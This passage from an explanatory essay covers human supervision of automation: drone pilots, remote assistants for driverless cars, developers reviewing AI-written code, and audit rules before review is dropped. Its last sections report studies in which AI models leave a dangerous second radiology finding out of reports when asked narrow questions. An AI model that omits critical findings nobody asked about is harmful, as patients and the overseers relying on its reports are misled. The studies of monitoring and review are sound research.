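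Adding a second drone mostly made pilots worse at searching and monitoring. It did not make them steer less accurately or give worse answers about the main targets. When tasks on the two screens overlapped, pilots also took longer on average to finish both than if they had done one after the other, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to switching back and forth.

In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon, alarms did not help pilots who were busy inspecting a target, but in this one they did. Wickens and colleagues attribute the difference to the small cash prizes they had added for the best performers, and suggest that tunnelling is partly a matter of choice. That is plausible, but it rests on comparing two separate experiments. A proper test would have offered prizes to some pilots and not to others.

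Wickens and colleagues give "only a very qualified" yes to the question of whether one pilot can control two drones. The automation in their experiment was essentially perfect, so the results do not show how well pilots controlling two drones would catch a silent failure.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Remote staff can help a driverless car when its software cannot find a way to proceed, for example because a parked lorry blocks its lane. If each car drives itself and signals when it needs help, one person can cover many cars. How many depends on how often several cars signal at once.

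Suppose, with invented numbers, that each car needs help 3% of the time. The fan-out formula would then allow about 33 cars per assistant. An assistant with only 20 cars is busy about 60% of the time, but when one car needs help, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the other 19 does too. If ten assistants share 200 cars, the chance that ten or more of the others need help at the same moment falls to about 8%. These figures assume that cars need help independently of each other. A power cut that put out traffic lights across a city could leave dozens of cars needing help at once, so average demand would be a poor guide to staffing.

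If a car can request help, the assistant doesn't have to notice the problem, but the car must detect it in time. The Uber car in Tempe did not, and an assistant waiting for requests could not have made up for that. She would also have known nothing about the scene when she started. Assistants who wait for requests should therefore be used to help cars that are stuck, not to replace somebody watching the road.

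### People who review the work of AI agents

A programmer who uses coding agents also becomes a supervisor, since the agent writes the code and the programmer decides whether to accept it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of changes as AI-written. AI may not account for the whole increase, since the paper estimated a gain of about 1.5 times when it compared developers who used AI with colleagues who did not in the same months.

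Reviewing did not keep up with the number of changes, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more changes than before, because the total had tripled, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

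The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it may mean that the AI reviewers caught errors people no longer looked for. It is much weaker evidence that nobody was missing errors, because developers can fix a bad change without reverting it and some flaws take months to cause trouble.

These review records don't measure attention. A reviewer might approve a change without comment after ten minutes of careful reading or after none at all. Interpreting these figures as complacency of the kind found in flight simulators relies on an analogy with cockpits. One result points the other way. Allowing for author, month and size, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

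To measure missed errors directly, researchers would need to know which changes contained errors, what the reviewers opened and read, and how much checking each change deserved. They could plant errors, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites evidence that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are.

*Counting the Bandages* also reports an experiment on how a reviewer's beliefs about the error rate affect checking. The reviewers, apparently prompted AI models rather than people, checked drafts and could look up the figures. Reviewers told that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers told the true rate looked something up every time, and no wrong figure got through. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing an error corrected it, so all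 the misses came from not looking. The same should hold for a person who decides how often to check based on the errors they expect. But people can also look at an error without seeing it, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they would miss.

The paper recommends auditing a type of task before anyone stops reviewing it. If skipping review is acceptable only when the error rate is below q, the reviewer should first complete about 3/q audits without finding an error. If q is 1%, that means 300 audits. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 audits without an error.

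### How many agents can one person run?

Fan-out is a rough estimate of how many agents one person can run at once. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its output takes ten minutes to review, one person can keep four agents going. If a newer agent works for two hours but its output takes an hour to review, the same person can manage only three, although each can be left alone for four times as long.

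Neglect time is also harder to determine for an agent than for a robot. A stopped robot is visibly idle, but an agent that misunderstood its instructions may look busy for two hours, even though its useful neglect time ended in the first few minutes. Checking early would catch the mistake, but each check interrupts the supervisor's other work. The pilots in the two-drone experiment lost time when they switched between screens, and a programmer moving between agents may also lose time recalling what each one was asked to do. That loss cannot be estimated from the drone results, because a programmer usually has minutes or hours to respond, while the pilots had seconds. Finding the best interval between checks requires measuring people as they supervise agents.

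### AI models that leave out what nobody asked about

If people cannot review everything, an AI model could act as a second observer, but how well this works may depend on its instructions. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule (a lump) and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the four models mentioned it in 8%, 9%, 48% and 53% of cases. They never mentioned it when told to report only the nodule, but this shows little more than that they followed the instruction.

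Shin found something similar with images. He placed a small star or disc on chest pictures and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, although it nearly always did when he asked it to describe everything in the picture.

Three more capable models differed greatly in how often they left out the second finding. GPT-5 omitted it in every usable answer about the nodule, though only nine pairs of answers were available for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted it at least 91% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned it, and did so in 96% of cases even when the instructions said that mentioning it would count as a failure. The problem therefore does not affect every model, but greater capability alone did not remove it.

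The results resemble human inattentional blindness in that a narrow task leads to the omission of something important and visible. Shin cites a study in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, though many of them had looked straight at it. The behaviour is similar, but Shin thinks the mechanism probably differs. People who miss the gorilla say, when asked afterwards, that they did not see it, but Shin's comparison of separate answers to separate instructions cannot show whether a model failed to detect the finding or detected it and left it out.

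Another result is also hard to explain by limited attention. A single narrow question about the nodule almost completely suppressed mentions of the second finding, but the Anthropic models began to mention it again when asked two or three questions. People, by contrast, usually miss more as a task becomes more demanding. The models' answers grew longer with each question, so Shin suggests that whether a model mentions the finding depends on how broad an answer it sets out to give.

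The practical lesson is to ask a second observer a broad question. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original case descriptions and 24 reports in which GPT-4o mini had left out the dangerous finding. Asked to flag anything clinically critical that was missing, Claude caught all 24 omissions. The benefit may have come from the broader question, not the second model, since GPT-4o mini also reported these findings when asked for everything. A second look by the same model might have worked as well.

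The second observer should also see the original evidence, not just the first model's account of it. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study in which misleading background information impaired AI code reviewers. Removing that information restored their ability to find errors, but a warning did not. A software company that relies on AI review therefore needs to know what its reviewers see and are told to look for, as well as how many changes they cover.

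Shin's test is small, and other AI models judged the answers. The second model caught 24 omissions out of 24, but a model that misses about one in ten could do the same. It also raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that contained no dangerous second finding. At that rate, if such findings occurred in one case in 100 and the model caught them all, only about one alert in 13 would be real. Somebody would have to check the false alerts too, and a supervisor who has just dismissed a dozen may not look closely at the next.
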